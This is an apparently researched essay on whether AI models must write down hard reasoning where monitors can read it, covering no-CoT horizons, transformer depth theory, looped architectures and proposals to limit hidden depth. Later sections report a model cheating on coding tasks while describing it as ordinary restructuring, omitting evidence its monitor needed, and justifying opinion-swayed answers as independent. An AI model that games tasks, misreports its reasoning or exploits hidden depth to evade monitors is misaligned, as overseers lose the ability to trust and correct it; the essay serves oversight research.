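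How researchers prompt a model also matters. OpenAI can switch off Astra's reasoning but doesn't plan to let customers do so. Outside researchers instead used the lowest reasoning setting they needed and told Astra that it was in "immediate-recall mode" and must begin its reply with the answer. They had used a different prompt for earlier models, and took one answer per question from Astra instead of eight. They doubt that this affected the results much, but running GPT-5.5 with the new prompt would show how much of the difference comes from the wording.

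OpenAI also found a large improvement with reasoning switched off, including on tasks where the model must immediately answer with a number and so cannot write its working in the answer instead. The new prompt is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

Other features of these tests probably make the horizons too short. Reasoning models rarely have to answer at once in training, so they may do worse than they could with practice. The main estimates also leave out filler tokens, which improved Astra's mathematics score. Ward and colleagues therefore describe their results as a lower bound on what models can do without readable reasoning. That is fair for performance on these questions, but remembered answers could still cause the results to overstate how much the models reason.

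## Does hard reasoning have to be written down?

No-CoT ability matters for oversight because of an argument that hard tasks force a model to reason in text, where a monitor can read it. Korbak and colleagues gave this as a reason to expect that monitoring could work. The argument has three premises:

1. A single forward pass can carry out only a limited number of steps that depend on one another.
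2. Some tasks need more dependent steps than that.
3. In a standard transformer, a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only through a token that the model writes.

If all three are true, a model that solves such a task must put some of its intermediate results into text. For a monitor to benefit, the text must also be readable and state the reasoning that produced the answer. This fourth premise does not follow from the other three.

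### What a fixed number of layers can do

The best evidence for a limit on the forward pass comes from complexity theory, which studies how the resources a problem requires grow with the size of the input. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that one forward pass of a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC<sup>0</sup>, assuming that the numbers inside the model have realistic precision. TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows polynomially with the size of the input. A threshold gate only checks whether at least, or at most, a certain number of its inputs are 1. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to far higher precision than any practical model uses.

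Graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path links two points in a network, probably lies outside TC<sup>0</sup>. Following a chain of logical statements to a conclusion is a problem of this kind. *Let Me Think!* (2025) describes the claim that TC<sup>0</sup> circuits can't solve graph connectivity as a common conjecture, so it is still unproven. The limit also concerns inputs that grow without bound, so a model with a fixed number of layers might still handle every network it is given in practice.

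To find out how large those networks could be, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, designed a looped transformer that solves connectivity. Let *B<sub>ℓ</sub>*(*i*, *j*) be true if a path of at most 2<sup>*ℓ*</sup> links connects points *i* and *j*. Then

$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j) \text{ for some point } k.$$

The model first finds all paths of one link, then joins pairs of them into paths of up to two links, then four, then eight, and so on. Each round takes two layers, and a network of *n* points needs 18 + 2⌈log<sub>2</sub> *n*⌉ layers. So 32 layers are enough for 128 points, and 80 layers for 2.1 billion.

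The second figure is much less impressive than it sounds, because the method also needs *n*<sup>3</sup> filler tokens for its computation. That is about two million tokens for 128 points and 10<sup>28</sup> for 2.1 billion. The design also uses attention heads that can attend to later tokens, which ordinary language models lack. Still, lack of depth clearly would not stop an 80-layer model from solving connectivity on networks of ordinary size.

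Merrill and Sabharwal also trained ordinary transformers to track rearrangements of five objects, and measured the longest sequence the best run at each size could handle with 95% accuracy. Each doubling of the length took about 4.8 more layers. According to their fitted line, 6 layers could handle about 23 rearrangements and 24 layers about 310. Doubling the width of the 6-layer model from 512 to 1,024 added only about seven rearrangements.

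Transformers may not learn the method for connectivity as easily. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites work in which transformers had more difficulty learning the task as the networks grew.

Extra layers can also replace a lot of written reasoning. A fixed-depth transformer remains limited to TC<sup>0</sup> if the number of tokens it writes grows only logarithmically with input length, so it would need a longer written chain to solve these problems. Logarithmic growth in depth, however, is enough to solve them. A modest increase in depth could therefore remove much of the text that a monitor can now read.

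### Counting the hidden steps

The number of layers is a crude measure of depth, since designers can define a layer in different ways. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead break a network's computation into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and count the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. For a function *f*, they define

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\; \max_{P \text{ in } C}\; \mathrm{Length}(P),$$

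where *C* is any circuit that computes *f* and *P* is any path through it from input to output. The size of *C* may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters in the network, which rules out a giant table listing the answer to every possible input. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between points that people can interpret. In a standard transformer those points are the tokens, so the measure covers one forward pass.

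A small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output performs nine operations in a row. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies an activation function, which makes two. Each unit in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by weights, adds the results in pairs over two rounds, and applies the activation function, which makes four more. The last three are the output's multiplication and two rounds of addition.

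The same calculation for Google's Gemma 3 models gives a depth of at most 4,490 for the 1B model and 11,662 for the 27B model, at their maximum context lengths. Context length matters little, since doubling it adds only 20 to the 27B model's depth. These figures are upper bounds because a shallower circuit might compute the same function. Depth is also not a count of reasoning steps, since much of it comes from adding up long lists of numbers.

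Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has proposed a version called NLS depth, with a specific but fairly permissive standard for what counts as text. A token breaks the hidden chain only if pretraining gave it its meaning and no later training passes gradients back through it. This excludes continuous thoughts and new symbols invented for reasoning. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

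$$\text{layers} \times \left(4\lceil \log_2 D \rceil + \lceil \log_2 T \rceil + 17\right),$$

where *D* is the length of the activation vectors and *T* the number of tokens. An 80-layer model with vectors of 8,192 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880.

No open model that reasons in ordinary text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and Redwood would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. Redwood thinks the measure overstates the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which contains long chains of operations that each take very little compute. It also doesn't account for ordinary post-training, even when that makes the written reasoning illegible. But a developer can calculate it before training a model.

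### Which tasks need a long chain

A task that takes many steps in sequence can still have a much shorter parallel solution, as with the counters. The important measure is how the required depth grows with the input under the best known method.

| Task | Depth needed |
|---|---|
| Parity and other modular counters | Fixed |
| Tracking rearrangements of five objects, graph connectivity | Grows with the logarithm of the input |
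| Working out the output of a large logic circuit, planning with uncertain outcomes | Probably grows faster than the logarithm |

Repeated doubling may be close to the best possible method for connectivity. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) describes a conjecture that parallel computers with limited memory per machine need a number of rounds proportional to log *n* to solve this problem.

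The problems in the last row are P-complete, which means that any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time can be converted into one of them. A very shallow parallel method for one would give a shallow method for all the others, and most theorists doubt that such methods exist. So there is good reason to think that some tasks are inherently serial, and that no practical number of layers would be enough for large versions of them.

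It is much less clear which useful or dangerous tasks belong in that row. The theory covers exact solutions to the hardest cases, but a model may need only a good answer to a typical case. It may also have memorized a result it would otherwise have to derive. The theory also does not establish whether a model needs a long chain to find a flaw in a program or decide whether to follow an instruction.

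It also doesn't apply to a puzzle of one fixed size, so those cases have to be tested. Astra's low scores on sudoku and KenKen in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* suggest that some kinds of search are still hard to do in one pass, even for puzzles that people solve in minutes. But the scores don't show whether the model lacks the depth or hasn't learned a suitable method.

### Getting results back without text

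The third premise is true of standard transformers, in which information moves up through the layers or on to later tokens. Other designs let it return to the early layers without passing through text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how the longest hidden chain grows in several of these designs. The table omits logarithmic factors and is based on the assumption that people can't interpret the hidden vectors.

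| Design | Longest hidden chain |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Number of layers |
| Recurrent layers that pass a state from token to token | Number of layers plus number of tokens |
| Continuous thoughts | Number of layers times number of thoughts |
| Stored memories made of activations | No fixed limit |

In a looped transformer, depth grows with the number of loops. If each token starts afresh and each loop reads only what the same loop stored for earlier tokens, the depth limit per token also applies to the whole response.

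Sharing stored data between loops removes that limit, because an early loop can then read what a later loop stored for the previous token. With Huginn's 16 memory slots, the chain could be around 16,000 loops long after 1,000 tokens. A developer who promised to limit the loops per token would therefore also have to say what each loop can read. A model might not learn to use such a chain for long reasoning, and there is no public evidence that Astra shares data between loops.

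### Why equal depth does not mean equal ability

A limit on depth rules out some computations, but it doesn't determine how well a model uses the depth it has. One 24-layer network might track rearrangements one per layer and handle at most 24, while another combines them in pairs and handles hundreds. A larger model can also store more facts and try more possibilities in parallel. Better training can improve all of this without adding layers.

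Recent models fit this pattern. Redwood found that the depth of open models had hardly grown in recent years, while models became far more capable. According to OpenAI, Astra's computation is at most twice as deep as GPT-4's, but the gap in ability is much larger.

One informal experiment gave OpenAI's models random lists of calculations such as "b = b − d" and asked for the final value of one variable, with no written reasoning. Astra got half the answers right on lists about four times as long as those on which GPT-5.6 Sol did, and about seven times as long as those on which GPT-4 did. The experimenter then noticed that Astra could predict some results without doing every step. In new versions without multiplication and division, which had made these shortcuts possible, Astra still led by a factor of about three.

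Even this is weak evidence about Astra's depth. One new version used only swaps, which a model can combine in pairs, so a list three times as long needs at most two more rounds of combining. The other version mixed addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation, and has no such obvious shortcut. It is better evidence that Astra can follow longer chains, but Astra could do so either by having more depth or by using the same depth better.

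### Two explanations for Astra

OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement at reasoning without written steps mainly to general capability. Pachocki credits better pretraining, and OpenAI researchers have said that monitorability fell because of a jump in intelligence, not because of the architecture. The rival explanation is that loops gave Astra more hidden depth. Redwood says that the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with added depth being a significant factor.

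In the system card's firmest statement about architecture, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain why Astra can better control what its written reasoning looks like. OpenAI also found that this control rises together with no-CoT ability. But its statement about control does not rule out that looping contributed to no-CoT ability itself.

By a rough calculation, depth could matter a great deal. "Think Fast" estimates from experiments on open models that a model needs only about 1.3 times as many layers to double its no-CoT horizon. At that rate, doubling the depth would lengthen the horizon about sixfold, not far below the almost ninefold difference between Astra and Sol in mathematics. But the paper expresses little confidence in the exact figure because the models also differed in other ways. Repeating a layer may also help less than adding a new one,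 and OpenAI has not published Sol's depth.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that a developer calculate one capability index from scores without written reasoning and another from overall scores, then check how the two have risen together in past models. If Astra's index without written reasoning rose by about as much as its overall index would predict, general capability would be enough to explain the rise. A much larger rise would suggest that something helps hidden reasoning in particular.

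The training data could still be the cause, so only a comparison of matched models with and without loops could isolate the effect of looping. Running Astra with fewer loops would take less compute, but the results would be harder to interpret because a model may do badly at any loop count it did not see in training. Comparing scores across tasks would also help, since looping should help most where each step depends on the last, while greater knowledge should also improve scores on questions that need only one lookup.

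### What Astra writes when nobody asks it to hide anything

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI did not encourage Astra to evade a monitor. Astra carried out a task, and then Sol, acting as the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. In some tests, the task included a hint, and Sol had to tell whether the hint had influenced Astra's answer. In others, Sol had to identify the steps in a solution or detect that Astra had cheated on a coding task.

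When the monitor had only the written reasoning, it did worse with Astra than with Sol at most reasoning lengths. Most of the overall gap arose because Astra wrote less, and what it wrote often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Astra also produced empty or nearly empty reasoning more often. The gap narrowed at longer lengths, and largely closed in three of the test environments.

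This is roughly what one would expect if Astra has less need to write things down. But comparing the models at equal reasoning length favors Astra. Its reasoning is much shorter than Sol's at medium effort, so matching the lengths means running Astra at a higher effort setting than Sol. With both at medium effort, which is closer to what a user of both models would see, Astra scored lower in almost every environment.

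In two environments, Astra remained harder to monitor even when its reasoning was long. One involved destructive actions, and the other tested whether a patient's opinion affected answers to health questions. The added information shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning justified them in a way that seemed independent of that information. The argument from depth doesn't rule this out, because an opinion can sway an answer without a long chain of steps. A model might write out every calculation a hard task requires and still leave out why it preferred one answer.

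The wording of a model's reasoning also matters. On coding tasks that the models could complete only by cheating, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly called it a way around the rules. OpenAI does not treat this as proof of deliberate concealment. The UK AI Security Institute could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases.

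However, a monitor given only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's answers more often acknowledged the added information. A monitor given everything generally did worse with Astra.

### Whether to limit hidden depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues want AI systems that can reason at length but have little opaque depth, and they suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs. After the reports about Astra, several researchers, some of them at OpenAI, called for developers to commit jointly to not building frontier models that reason mainly in hidden states. They worry mainly about future models, because a developer may be able to train a looped model with few loops and increase the number later, whereas adding ordinary layers makes all of pretraining slower and more expensive. Redwood estimates that even doubling depth through looping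 would equal years of growth in ordinary models.

Others reply that looping adds no special risk at equal depth. On this view, a 32-layer model that runs twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once. It may even be slightly easier, since reusing the same parameters restricts what the model can compute.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The claim about equal depth is plausible for loops that do not share stored data, and it is a good reason to limit total depth instead of banning loops. But it doesn't address the concern that depth will stop being equal once it can be increased just by changing a setting.

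It would be difficult to choose a limit on how many serial operations a model may perform without readable output. Under one proposed definition, an AI that relies primarily on text can perform up to 100,000, with a forward pass of GPT-3 counted as about 400. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' method gives up to 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, a far smaller model, so any limit would also need to specify how to count operations. Models can also become more capable without an increase in serial depth, so they could stay within any such limit while needing to write less and less.

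Redwood therefore treats depth as a complement to direct tests of monitorability and no-CoT ability. It asks companies to publish externally verified depth figures for all their models near the frontier, including internal prototypes, along with a policy on how they will trade performance against monitorability. It does not propose a maximum depth. OpenAI has instead committed not to let monitoring degrade beyond a certain point without new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations, but the system card does not specify that point.
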